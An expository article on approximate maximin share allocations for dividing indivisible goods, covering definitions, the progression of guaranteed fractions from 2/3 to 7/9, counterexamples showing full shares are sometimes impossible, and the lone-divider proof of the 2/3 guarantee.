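# Approximate maximin share allocations: the 2/3 guarantee and its improvements

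## What a maximin share is and what it means to guarantee a fraction of it

The maximin share is a standard of fairness for dividing indivisible goods, such as the houses, cars and works of art in an estate. The people who receive goods are the agents, a set of goods is a bundle, and an allocation divides all the goods into one bundle per agent. An agent's maximin share is the highest value she could guarantee herself if she split the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and then received the bundle worth least to her.

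Three or more agents cannot always all receive their full shares, so researchers ask what fraction of the share an allocation can always provide. Procaccia and Wang proved in 2014 that 2/3 is always possible, and by 2025 the proven fraction had risen to 7/9. In November 2026, two groups independently proved that the fraction tends to 1 as the number of agents grows (Feige and Grinberg, 2026, *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *$(1-\varepsilon)$-MMS Allocations*).

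### From cut and choose to the maximin share

Two people can share a cake by cut and choose. One cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and the other takes the piece she prefers. Neither would then want to swap, and with a cake this means each receives at least half of it by her own measure. For n agents, the corresponding amount is the proportional share, which is an agent's value for everything divided by n.

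When goods are indivisible, no positive fraction of the proportional share can be guaranteed to every agent. Suppose that two agents each value a single painting at 10. The proportional share of each is 5, but one of them must go without the painting and receive 0, which is less than any positive fraction of 5. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) observe in *Fair Enough* that the same thing happens whenever there are several agents and only one good.

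Cut and choose still makes sense for indivisible goods if the cutter doesn't have to make the two bundles equal. She instead splits the goods so that the worse bundle is as valuable to her as possible, and the value of that bundle is her maximin share. If the only good is a painting, one bundle must be empty, so her maximin share is 0 and she gets at least that much even if she receives nothing.

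For two agents, this procedure always gives both their full maximin shares, a result that Kurokawa and colleagues credit to Bouveret and Lemaître. The argument requires additive valuations, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. The cutter gets at least her share because she divided the goods so that even the worse bundle is worth that much to her. Let T be the chooser's value for all the goods. Her values for the two bundles add up to T, so the better one is worth at least T/2. Her maximin share is at most T/2, because any way she split the goods, one bundle would be worth T/2 or less. She therefore gets at least her share without having to calculate it.

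The second half of that argument holds for any number of agents. Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2015) state in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* that the maximin share is never larger than the proportional share, T/n. If an agent could split the goods into n bundles each worth more than T/n to her, the bundles together would be worth more than T, which is impossible. The two shares are equal when she can split the goods into n bundles of equal value.

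When the goods can't be divided into bundles of equal value to the agent, her maximin share is smaller than her proportional share, sometimes much smaller. In one of their examples, an agent values five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, after multiplying by six to clear the fractions. With three agents, her proportional share is 12/3 = 4. Her maximin share is only 3, because a bundle worth more than 3 needs at least two goods, and three such bundles would need six.

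With three agents, having one divide the goods and the others choose no longer guarantees each chooser her maximin share, because two choosers may want the same bundle. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that with three or more agents, some sets of goods cannot be divided so that everyone gets her full share.

### Where the idea came from

Budish (2011) introduced the maximin share in its present form in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, while looking for a fair way to assign course schedules to students without using money. Budish built on concepts from Moulin (1990), *Uniform externalities*. A draft of the paper, Budish (2008), interprets the definition in two ways. The first is divide and choose against hostile opponents, who leave the divider with the bundle she likes least. The second is a guarantee from behind what Moulin called a "thin veil of ignorance", where the agent knows her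 own tastes and the goods on offer but not the other agents' tastes.

In a small example from the draft, two students divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, and each may take at most two objects. One student values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2. Her best split puts the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, so her maximin share is 28. If the other student chooses first and takes both diamonds, she is left with rocks worth 5, which violates the standard. Budish admits that the standard is modest, because when there is only one diamond and one rock, the student who gets the rock has received her maximin share.

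Budish allowed preferences in which courses complement or substitute for one another. Most later work builds on the additive version, which comes from Bouveret and Lemaître's *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*. Valuations are additive from here on unless stated otherwise.

### The definitions

Let M be the set of goods and let $v_i(S)$ be the value of a bundle S to agent i, which is never negative. Her maximin share, or MMS, is

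$$\mathrm{MMS}_i=\max_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)}\ \min_{1\le j\le n} v_i(P_j),$$

where the maximum runs over all ways of partitioning M into n bundles. For each partition she looks at the bundle worth least to her, and she keeps the partition for which this least value is highest. Any partition into n bundles that are each worth at least $\mathrm{MMS}_i$ to her is an MMS partition for agent i. Nothing in the formula refers to the other agents except their number.

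An allocation that gives agent i the bundle $A_i$ is an α-MMS allocation if

$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ \alpha\cdot \mathrm{MMS}_i \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

With α = 1, every agent receives at least her full share. An instance consists of a set of agents, a set of goods and the agents' values for those goods. The best factor for n agents, written $\alpha_n$, is the largest α such that every instance with n agents has an α-MMS allocation. Proving that a 2/3-MMS allocation always exists therefore shows that $\alpha_n$ is at least 2/3 for every n. To show that $\alpha_n$ is at most some number c, it is enough to find one instance with n agents in which no allocation achieves a factor above c.

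A threshold that depends only on an agent's own valuation and the number of agents cannot exceed the maximin share and still be met in every instance. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, point to the case in which all agents have the same valuation. Any allocation is then a partition that each agent could have made, so at least one agent receives a bundle worth no more than the maximin share.

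The fraction α was also used in practice on Spliddit, a public fair-division website that Kurokawa and Procaccia helped to build. Users entered their values by spreading a fixed number of points over the goods. The site's first method for dividing goods tried three standards, from strongest to weakest: no agent envies another, every agent gets her proportional share, and every agent gets at least a fraction α of her maximin share, with α as large as possible. It then picked the allocation with the highest total value among those that met the strongest feasible standard. The first two standards are sometimes infeasible, but some α above 2/3 is always feasible, so users were always guaranteed at least that fraction of their maximin share.

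### A running example

Three agents, A, B and C, divide eleven goods, $g_1$ to $g_{11}$. They rank the goods in the same order, though with ties, and value them as follows.

| Agent | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | Each of $g_4$ to $g_{10}$ | $g_{11}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 27 |

Each total is 27, so each proportional share is 9 and no maximin share can be larger than 9. All three agents reach 9 exactly, with different partitions:

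- A: 5 + 4, then 3 + 2 + 2 + 2, then 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.
- B: 5 + 2 + 2, then 5 + 2 + 2, then 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.
- C: 5 + 2 + 2, then 3 + 2 + 2 + 2, then 3 + 2 + 2 + 2.

A guarantee of 2/3 therefore means that each agent receives a bundle she values at 6 or more. Suppose A gets $g_1$ and $g_{11}$, B gets $g_2$ and $g_3$, and C gets the remaining seven goods. They value their bundles at 6, 7 and 14 respectively. This allocation achieves 2/3-MMS but no higher fraction, because A receives only 6 of her 9, and C's 14 does not make up for this. A guarantee of 3/4 would require at least 6.75, which means at least 7 because the values are whole numbers. A guarantee of 7/9 would also require at least 7.

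This instance has an allocation that gives everyone her full share. A takes $g_1$ and $g_2$, C takes $g_3$ to $g_6$, and B takes $g_7$ to $g_{11}$, so each gets a value of 9. The allocation is easy to spot because there are only three agents and the numbers are small. General procedures can't rely on that, but the example is useful for following how they work.

### Why every share can be set to 1

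Proofs in this field usually begin by assuming that every agent's maximin share is 1. This loses no generality when the share is positive. Multiplying all of agent i's values by a positive number c multiplies the value of every bundle by c, including the worst bundle in each partition, so her maximin share is also multiplied by c. The ratio $v_i(A_i)/\mathrm{MMS}_i$, which determines whether she has received a fraction α of her share, does not change. Setting c = 1/$\mathrm{MMS}_i$ therefore makes her share 1 without affecting the guarantee. An agent whose share is 0 cannot be rescaled this way, but any bundle satisfies her, even an empty one.

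Each agent rescales her own values separately, so this step doesn't assume that one agent's unit of value equals another's. In the running example, all three agents divide by 9. The first good is then worth 5/9 to each of them, and a 2/3 guarantee requires a bundle worth at least 2/3. In general, after rescaling, every agent can split the goods into n bundles that are each worth at least 1 to her. She therefore values all the goods together at n or more, and any bundle worth at least α to her meets the α guarantee.

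### Existence and computation

Rescaling requires knowing the shares, which are hard to compute. Deciding whether a single agent's maximin share reaches a given number is NP-complete, as Amanatidis and colleagues note, so nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even with two bundles, the task includes the classical problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

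Researchers therefore ask separately whether an α-MMS allocation exists in every instance and whether an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. An existence proof may take the agents' shares as given, even if it describes a step-by-step procedure. Many algorithms estimate the shares and therefore guarantee only α − ε, for any fixed ε > 0 that the user picks, and a smaller ε takes more time. Some algorithms guarantee the full α and run in strongly polynomial time, where the bound on the number of steps depends only on the numbers of agents and goods, not on the size of the values.

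Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete*, proved that deciding whether a given instance has an allocation that gives everyone her full share is hard even for five agents. The class $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP-complete questions. This result does not prevent an algorithm from guaranteeing a fraction such as 7/9, because the algorithm does not need to determine whether full shares are possible.

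### The record factors

The best known factor that applies to every number of agents is 7/9, from Huang and Zhou (2025), *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*. Their paper also lists the earlier factors, with separate columns for existence and computation. Procaccia and Wang proved the 2/3 guarantee, which appears in extended form in *Fair Enough*, and Ghodsi and colleagues raised it to 3/4 in 2018. Three papers then went slightly beyond 3/4: Garg and Taki (2021), *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares*; Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023), *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation*; and Akrami and Garg (2024), *Breaking the 3/4 Barrier for Approximate Maximin Share*. Heidari and colleagues made the first larger improvement, to 10/13.

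Two of the factors depend on n and fall towards 3/4 as n grows. The 2023 formula equals 7/9 for up to seven agents, so the 2025 record improves the existence guarantee only for eight or more. The small constant that Akrami and Garg added in 2024 does not shrink as n grows, so their factor exceeds the 2023 formula for more than 240 agents. Researchers have proved better factors than those in the table for three agents, for four, and for very large numbers of agents.

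| Factor that always exists | Approximate value | Authors and year | Factor found in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.667 | Procaccia and Wang, 2014 | 2/3 − ε (Amanatidis and colleagues, 2015) |
| 3/4 | 0.750 | Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018 | 3/4 − ε |
| 3/4 + 1/(12n) | above 0.750 | Garg and Taki, 2021 | 3/4, strongly polynomial |
| 3/4 + min(1/36, 3/(16n − 4)) | above 0.750 | Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2023 | none stated |
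| 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.751 | Akrami and Garg, 2024 | none stated |
| 10/13 | 0.769 | Heidari and colleagues, 2025 | 10/13 − ε |
| 7/9 | 0.778 | Huang and Zhou, 2025 | 7/9, strongly polynomial |

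## Why the full maximin share cannot always be given

None of the factors in the table can be raised to 1, because some instances have no allocation that gives every agent her full maximin share.

If no allocation gives every agent her full maximin share, the agents' valuations must differ enough. When all agents have the same valuation, any of their MMS partitions satisfies everyone. When all but one have the same valuation, a version of cut and choose still works. One of the agents with the shared valuation divides the goods into n bundles using her MMS partition, the agent with the different valuation takes the bundle she values most, and the others take any of the remaining bundles. As with two agents, the chooser gets at least her full share. A counterexample with three agents therefore needs three different valuations, and one with only two distinct valuations needs at least two agents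 with each.

### Twelve goods and a loss of one unit

For three agents, Kurokawa and colleagues use twelve goods, which they arrange in a grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}17&25&12&1\\2&22&3&28\\11&0&21&23\end{pmatrix}$$

Each good is worth one million, plus a thousand times its number in the grid, plus a correction of a few units that depends on the agent. The twelve numbers are all different, so each identifies its good. Good 17, for example, has a correction of 3 for every agent, so it is worth 1,017,003 to all of them.

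Each row of the grid sums to 55. There are two other ways to split the goods into three groups of four that each sum to 55. These three partitions contain nine groups, and no other group of four has that sum. Each agent has a different one of the three partitions, and the agent's corrections match it. Goods not listed in the last column have a correction of 0.

| Agent | Her partition | Her corrections |
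|---|---|---|
| 1 | {17, 25, 12, 1}, {2, 22, 3, 28}, {11, 0, 21, 23} | +3 on 17; −1 on 25, 12 and 1 |
| 2 | {17, 25, 2, 11}, {12, 22, 0, 21}, {1, 3, 28, 23} | +3 on 17; −1 on 25, 2 and 11 |
| 3 | {17, 12, 3, 23}, {25, 2, 28, 0}, {1, 22, 11, 21} | +3 on 17; −1 on 12, 3 and 23 |

In an agent's own partition, the corrections cancel within the group that contains good 17 and are 0 everywhere else. Each of her three bundles is therefore worth 4,000,000 + 55,000 = 4,055,000. This is a third of her value for all the goods, so it is her maximin share.

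Suppose an allocation gave all three agents this much. Three goods are worth at most 3,076,003, so everyone would need at least four goods, and with twelve goods everyone would have exactly four. The grid numbers add up to 165, or three times 55, so if one agent's numbers added up to more than 55, another's would add up to 54 or less, and that agent's bundle would be worth at most 4,054,003. Each bundle would therefore have to be one of the nine groups in the table. Groups from different partitions always share a good, so all three bundles would have to come from the same agent's partition.

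If the goods are divided according to agent 1's partition, agents 2 and 3 both value the bundle with good 17 at more than 4,055,000, but for each of them the other two bundles contain a good with a correction of −1 and nothing to offset it. Only one of them can have good 17, so the other receives at most 4,054,999. The same conflict arises between agents 1 and 3 over agent 2's partition, and between agents 1 and 2 over agent 3's.

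Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang first proved in *When Can the Maximin Share Guarantee Be Guaranteed?* (2016) that for every n ≥ 3, some instance with n agents and at most 3n + 4 goods has no allocation that gives everyone her full share. Their construction replaced an earlier one that used $n^n$ goods.

For n ≥ 4 agents, the counterexample uses an n-by-n grid of numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each positive entry is a good, and the only ways to sort the goods into n groups that each add up to 1 are by rows and by columns. At least two "column agents" value the goods in the last column slightly below their grid entries, except for the one in the bottom corner, which they value correspondingly more. Their columns still add up to 1, but the bottom row is now the only row worth 1 or more to them. At least two "row agents" have similarly adjusted values along the bottom row, so the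 last column is the only column worth 1 or more to them. If each agent gets a row, only one column agent can get the bottom row, and any other column agent gets less than 1. If each agent gets a column, the same happens to the row agents with the last column. Any other allocation leaves someone further below 1, if the adjustments are small enough.

### From one part in four million to one part in forty

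The twelve-good instance shows only that the best factor for three agents is below 1 by about one part in four million. In *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021) found a much larger gap with only nine goods. Their three agents, R, C and U, each have a maximin share of 40.

| Good | R | C | U | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_2$ | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
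| $e_3$ | 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| $e_4$ | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| $e_5$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $e_6$ | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| $e_7$ | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| $e_8$ | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $e_9$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bundles worth 40 | $e_7e_8e_9$, $e_4e_5e_6$, $e_1e_2e_3$ | $e_1e_4e_7$, $e_2e_5e_8$, $e_3e_6e_9$ | $e_2e_4$, $e_3e_5e_7$, $e_1e_6e_8e_9$ | |

The proof uses the last column, which lists the highest value any agent gives each good. These values add up to 122. If every agent received at least 40, each bundle would be worth between 40 and 122 − 80 = 42 by these values.

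No single good is worth 40 or more, and the only pair worth between 40 and 42 is $e_2$ with $e_4$, at 42. That pair leaves exactly 40 for each of the other two bundles. The bundle containing $e_3$, which is worth 23, can then total 40 only if its other goods are $e_5$ and $e_7$, so the allocation is U's partition. R and C both value the pair at 42 and the other two bundles at 39, so at least one of them gets less than 40.

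If no bundle is a pair, all three contain three goods. Good $e_9$, worth 9, must then be bundled with two goods worth between 31 and 33 together, and only $e_3$ with $e_6$ or $e_7$ with $e_8$ have that total. Either choice makes a bundle worth 42 and leaves exactly 40 for each of the others. Good $e_4$, worth 26, must then go with $e_5$ and $e_6$, which gives R's partition, or with $e_1$ and $e_7$, which gives C's. In R's partition, C and U both value one bundle at 42 and the others at 39, and in C's partition the same is true of R and U. Every allocation therefore leaves someone with at most 39, which is 39/40 of her maximin share.

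Feige and colleagues also showed that no instance with three agents and nine goods has a larger loss than the one above. They sorted the possible counterexamples into finitely many classes and had a computer find the largest loss in each by linear programming. With at most nine goods and whole-number values, full shares are always possible when no agent's values total more than 119, and the totals in the instance above are 120.

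"A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations" gives, for every n of at least 4, an instance with at most 3n + 3 goods in which every allocation leaves someone with at most $1-1/n^4$ of her maximin share. In the earlier construction by Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, the loss shrinks exponentially as n grows. Both constructions arrange the goods in a grid, where some agents get their maximin share by dividing the goods into rows and others by dividing them into columns. The newer one also allows many other partitions, as long as each leaves some agent short. The grid can then contain much smaller whole numbers, which makes a loss of one unit a larger fraction of an agent's share. With four agents, every share is 68 and someone receives at most 67.

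### Four agents and eleven goods

*Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) lowered the upper bound to 20/21, using an instance with two agents of type 1 and two of type 2.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 84 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
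| Type 1 minus type 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each agent can split the goods into four bundles worth 21 each. Agents of type 1 use abc, def, ghi and jk, while agents of type 2 use dgj, aek, bh and cfi. Since 21 is a quarter of the total value of 84, no split can do better, so 21 is every agent's maximin share. Ezra and Garbuz had a computer check all $4^{11}$ allocations, just over four million, and in the best of them the worst-off agent gets a bundle worth 20.

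A calculation by hand explains why 21 is out of reach. Suppose that everyone received at least 21, and call whatever an agent has beyond 21 her surplus. If S is the set of goods that goes to type 1, those two agents have $v_1(S)$ between them and the type 2 agents have $84-v_2(S)$. The four surpluses therefore add up to $v_1(S)-v_2(S)$, which is the sum of the last row of the table over the goods in S. This total is never more than 5, and each of c and j lowers it by 2 if it goes to type 1. The two most valuable goods, b and k, can go to the types in four ways:

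- **k to type 1, b to type 2.** The total surplus is at most 1, and it would be negative if type 1 also had c or j. The agent with k has 18 and needs 3 or 4 more. Without c and j, her only goods worth less than 7 are a and e, which add at most 2.
- **Both to type 1.** The total surplus is at most 4, so different agents must hold b and k, which are worth 35 together. Without c or j, both holders need another good worth at least 7, which gives them surpluses of at least 3 and 4. With one of c and j, the total is at most 2, but the holder who lacks it has a surplus of at least 3. With both c and j, the total is negative unless type 1 also has f and g. It is then 0, but those six goods are worth 58 to type 1, not 42.
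- **Both to type 2.** The total surplus is at most 2, so different agents must again hold them. The agent with k has 19, and only a and e together bring her to between 21 and 23. The agent with b has 14 and must add h or i. She can't use f, worth 9, because the total surplus is below 2 unless f goes to type 1. The six remaining goods are worth only 40 to type 1, whose two agents need 42.
- **b to type 1, k to type 2.** The total surplus is at most 5, and this case depends on who gets a and e.

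In the last case, suppose first that the agent with k does not have both a and e. She then needs a good worth at least 5, so her surplus is at least 3. The agent with b must have c or j, because otherwise she would need a good worth at least 7 and would have a surplus of at least 3 too. Giving c or j to a type 1 agent reduces the total surplus to at most 3, so everyone else must have exactly 21, and both f and g must go to type 1. The agent with b reaches 21 with one of c and j and one of a and e. The other type 1 agent has f and g, worth 17 together, and no remaining goods available to her add exactly 4.

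Suppose that the agent with k has both a and e. The agent with b must then add one of g, h and i, for a surplus of 3, because every other addition either leaves her short or exceeds the total surplus. One agent of each type still has to share c, d, f, j and the two remaining goods from g, h and i. If the type 1 agent takes neither c nor j, she needs three of the other four goods, which leaves the type 2 agent with at most 20. If the type 1 agent takes exactly one of c and j, the total surplus is at most 3, and the agent with b has used all of it. The type 1 agent must therefore have exactly 21, and her goods must include f. Together, f and either c or j give her 13, but the remaining goods, worth 10, 7 and 7, cannot add exactly 8. If she takes both c and j, the total surplus is at most 1, which is less than the 3 already used.

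The best factor that holds for every number of agents therefore lies between 7/9 and 20/21.

### An upper bound for large numbers of agents

The bound of 20/21 comes from an instance with four agents and does not apply to every larger number of agents. As n grows, the best factor tends to 1, so the unavoidable loss, which is the gap between the best factor and 1, shrinks to zero. Ezra and Garbuz showed that the best factor for n agents is at most $1-\Omega(1/\log^2 n)$ for all sufficiently large n, so the loss is at least some fixed positive multiple of $1/\log^2 n$. At n = 65,536, their proof gives a loss of at least about one part in 100 million, whereas $1/n^4$ is about one part in $2\times10^{19}$.

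Each agent gets a different string of k zeros and ones, where k is about 8 log n. The strings come from an error-correcting code in which any two differ in at least k/4 places. A list of 2k labels is divided into k pairs, and each agent's string picks one label from each pair, so at least k/4 of one agent's labels are missing from any other agent's set.

An agent's value for a good is three times a weight that is the same for everyone, plus a small correction that may depend on her labels. In the table below, T is the weight of a full bundle, and H is the part that a Z good lacks. Each label j has its own number $x_j$, and U is the sum of $x_j$ over an agent's labels. The code ensures that U is the same for every agent.

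| Good | How many | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | n − 2k − 2 | T | 0 |
| $Z_j$ | one per label | T − H | +1 |
| G | k | H | −1 |
| $X_j$ | one per label | $x_j$ | 0 if j is her label, otherwise −1 |
| $Y_j$ | one per label | H − $x_j$ | +1 if j is her label, otherwise 0 |
| P | 1 | T − U | 0 |
| Q | 1 | T − kH + U | −k |

Each agent can make n bundles of weight T in which the corrections cancel. She makes each D good its own bundle. For each of her own labels, she puts $Z_j$ with a G good, and for every other label, she puts $Z_j$ with $X_j$ and $Y_j$. She puts P with the X goods for her labels and Q with the Y goods for those labels. Her maximin share is therefore 3T.

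In any allocation that gives everyone nearly this much, the weights force every D good to be alone, every Z good to go with either a G good or a matching pair of X and Y goods, and everything left over to go with P or Q. Whoever gets Q starts with a correction of −k, and to offset it she needs almost all the Y goods for her labels. These Y goods nearly fill her bundle, and the matching X goods can't go with a Z good without them, so most of those X goods must go with P.

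The agent who gets P loses one unit for every X good outside her own labels, so she can accept only a few such goods. Nearly all the labels of the agent who gets Q would therefore have to be labels of the agent who gets P. But the code ensures that at least k/4 of them are not, so some agent must fall short by more than k/24. Each share is $204k^3$, so this loss, as a fraction of the share, is a fixed multiple of $1/k^2$, where k is proportional to log n.

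### How few goods guarantee full shares

This construction uses only n + O(log n) goods, so the number beyond one per agent is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Previous counterexamples for large n needed about 3n goods. Full shares are always possible when there are few enough goods. Bouveret and Lemaître proved this for up to n + 3 goods, Kurokawa and colleagues for n + 4, and Feige and colleagues for n + 5. For three agents, full shares are therefore guaranteed with up to eight goods, and the instance with nine goods shows that this limit can't be raised. The running example has three agents and eleven goods, so it falls outside the guarantee, but it still has an allocation with full shares.

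Hummel (2023), in *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees*, proved that for any fixed c, n agents can all receive their maximin shares from n + c goods if n is large enough. The proof relies on finding agents with the same MMS partition. Hummel assumes that all agents rank the goods in the same order, because Bouveret and Lemaître had shown that proving this case is enough. Suppose c is less than n and an agent's share is positive. Then at most c bundles in her MMS partition contain more than one good, so at least n − c bundles are single goods. Each of the n − c most valuable goods is therefore worth at least a full share to her, and she has an MMS partition in which each of these goods is a bundle by itself and the other 2c goods form c bundles.

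The number of ways to divide 2c goods into c bundles does not depend on n, so with enough agents, at least c − 1 of them must divide these goods in the same way. Of the other agents, n − c take the most valuable goods and one chooses her favourite of the c bundles in this common division. The c − 1 agents who divide the goods this way take the remaining bundles.

This simple count requires a very large number of agents, so Hummel used a more detailed argument to show that $0.6597^c\cdot c!$ agents are enough. For eight extra goods, that is about 1,450 agents. For smaller c, Hummel proved that a maximin share allocation always exists with n + 6 goods unless there are three agents, and with n + 7 goods if there are at least eight agents. With four agents, the limit is exactly ten goods, since Ezra and Garbuz's counterexample has eleven.

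In *On MMS allocations with few items*, Feige (2026) replaced the factorial with an exponential bound, which makes the number of safe extra goods proportional to log n. The proof first sets aside goods that many agents would each accept as a full share. These goods can satisfy whichever agents remain at the end, so the only difficult step is satisfying some d agents, where d is at most c, from a set of at most 2c goods.

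To find those agents, Feige lists each agent's bundles from the one with the most goods to the one with the fewest. Suppose that in some agent's list the largest bundle is acceptable to at least one agent, the second largest to at least two, and so on. Then each bundle in turn can go to a new agent who accepts it. If no agent has such a list, every list contains a bundle in some position j ≥ 2 that fewer than j agents accept. That bundle contains at most 1/j of the goods, and the number of sets that small is limited. This limits the number of agents to roughly $4^c$, or about $2.09^c$ by a more careful argument, so a solution exists whenever there are more agents than that.

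Together, the two 2026 papers show that the largest number of goods for which full shares are always possible is n + Θ(log n), so the number of goods beyond n lies between two fixed multiples of log n. For additive valuations, Feige proved that full shares are always possible with about 1.088 log n extra goods when n is large.

### Why counterexamples rarely turn up by chance

Before anyone had found a counterexample, Bouveret and Lemaître generated instances from several distributions of values, and every instance had an allocation that gave all agents their full maximin shares. Kurokawa and colleagues also found no counterexample in their experiments. Spliddit told its users that they were "extremely likely" to receive their full maximin shares. Two theorems support this claim when agents' values are random and independent.

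Amanatidis and colleagues analysed a procedure in which n agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining good, assuming that each agent's value for each good is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With at least 2n goods, the procedure gives every agent her proportional share, and so at least her maximin share, with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. The chance of failure is at most of order 1/n with more than 2n goods, and of order (log n)/n with exactly 2n. With 2.4 goods per agent, for instance, it is below 1.7/n for 41 or more agents, which is under 2% for 100 agents. For a fixed number of agents, the chance of failure also falls towards 0 as the number of goods grows.

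If there are fewer than 2n goods, one agent at a time first takes her favourite good, until exactly two goods are left for each remaining agent. Any partition of fewer than 2n goods into n bundles has a bundle with at most one good, so an agent's favourite good is worth at least her maximin share. The remaining agents then take turns as before.

Kurokawa and colleagues allowed each agent to have her own distribution of values between 0 and 1. All values must still be independent, and the variance of each distribution must be at least some positive constant. The probability that full shares are possible then tends to 1 as the number of agents or the number of goods grows. When goods are plentiful, there is usually an allocation in which nobody envies anyone else, and such an allocation gives everyone her maximin share. When goods are scarcer, the proof matches agents with goods near the top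 of their own rankings. An agent's MMS partition then usually contains a bundle with no more goods than she receives, all ranked below hers. Their theorem covers many distributions besides the uniform one, but does not give the rate of convergence that Amanatidis and colleagues obtained.

Both theorems on random values depend on independence, which makes agents very unlikely to agree closely about what each good is worth. In the counterexamples they agree almost completely. No two agents differ by more than one unit on any good in the instances with nine and twelve goods, or by more than three in the one with eleven. The theorems are therefore of little use for an estate whose heirs have similar opinions of what everything is worth. A counterexample also needs values that fit together precisely, and Kurokawa and colleagues note that even slight changes to the values in theirs make full shares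 possible. Coarse values can rule out counterexamples. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that full shares are always possible when every good is worth 0, 1 or 2 to every agent.

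## The first proof that two thirds is always possible

Procaccia and Wang proved in 2014 that every agent can always receive at least 2/3 of her maximin share, in the same paper that showed that full shares are sometimes impossible. In their procedure, one agent divides the goods, some agents leave with bundles they accept, and the others start again with what remains. In the 2018 journal version, Kurokawa and colleagues call this algorithm unintuitive and give a completely different proof, which rotates bundles among the agents. Hummel (2024), in *Maximin Shares in Hereditary Set Systems*, applied the pattern of the original proof to agents who can only use certain combinations of goods, and showed that they can always receive at least half of their maximin shares.

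### Divide, mark, match and repeat

The procedure resembles the lone divider method for cutting a cake, which Steinhaus described for three people and Kuhn extended to any number in 1967. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi (2019) trace the connection in *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division*. For goods, let every agent's maximin share be 1 and let α be the fraction to guarantee. A bundle is acceptable to an agent if she values it at α or more.

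1. One of the remaining agents, the divider, splits the remaining goods into as many bundles as there are remaining agents, all of them acceptable to her.
2. Each of the other agents marks the bundles that are acceptable to her.
3. The divider, and possibly some of the others, each take one bundle that they find acceptable and leave. They may only take bundles that none of the waiting agents marked.
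4. The waiting agents pool the goods in the other bundles and go back to step 1.

In the running example, the procedure can finish in one round. For three agents α will turn out to be 3/4, so a bundle is acceptable if it is worth at least 3/4 of 9, or 6.75. If A divides the goods by her MMS partition, B values the three bundles at 10, 8 and 9, and C values them at 8, 9 and 10. All three agents accept every bundle, so the bundles can be assigned in any order.

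The restriction in step 3 matters when agents want the same bundle. Suppose there are three agents and both non-dividers mark only the first bundle. If one of them took it, the remaining two bundles would be worth less than 2α in total to the other, so she could not split their goods into two acceptable bundles. The divider therefore takes one of the two bundles that nobody else marked, and the other two agents divide the rest.

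At least one agent leaves in each round, so the procedure ends, and everyone who leaves has an acceptable bundle. If one agent is still waiting when all the others have gone, she gets the remaining goods. She values the n − 1 bundles the others took at less than α each and all the goods together at n or more, so the remaining goods are worth more than 1 to her.

Only step 1 could fail, because a later divider has to make acceptable bundles from what is left. This is easy with a cake. If each piece already taken was worth less than 1/n of the cake to her, the remainder is worth more than 1/n per remaining person, and she can cut it anywhere. With indivisible goods, the remainder may be worth enough in total but impossible to divide into acceptable bundles, because she can't split individual goods.

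### Why the leftovers are good enough

The proof uses the following lemma. If ℓ bundles have been removed and an agent values each of them at less than α, then she can split the remaining goods into n − ℓ bundles, each worth at least α to her.

Procaccia and Wang's own analysis is long and technical, but Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi found a short argument, which is easiest to follow with α = 2/3. It starts from the agent's MMS partition of all the goods, before anyone left. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that each of its n bundles was worth exactly 1 to her, since a higher value only makes the task easier. The departed goods may have come from any of these bundles, so she sorts the bundles by how much value they lost:

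- A bundle that lost at most 1/3 is still worth at least 2/3, so she keeps it as it is.
- A bundle that lost more than 1/3 but at most 2/3 is still worth at least 1/3, so she joins it with another bundle of this kind.
- A bundle that lost more than 2/3 no longer counts, and she can add its remaining goods to any other bundle.

She began with n bundles and can lose up to ℓ of them. Writing off a bundle or joining two lowers the number by one. She writes off a bundle only if it has lost more than 2/3 of a unit of value, and joins two only if each has lost more than 1/3, so either step requires a loss of more than 2/3. But the ℓ departed bundles were each worth less than 2/3 to her, so the total loss is less than 2ℓ/3, which is too little to lower the number by more than ℓ.

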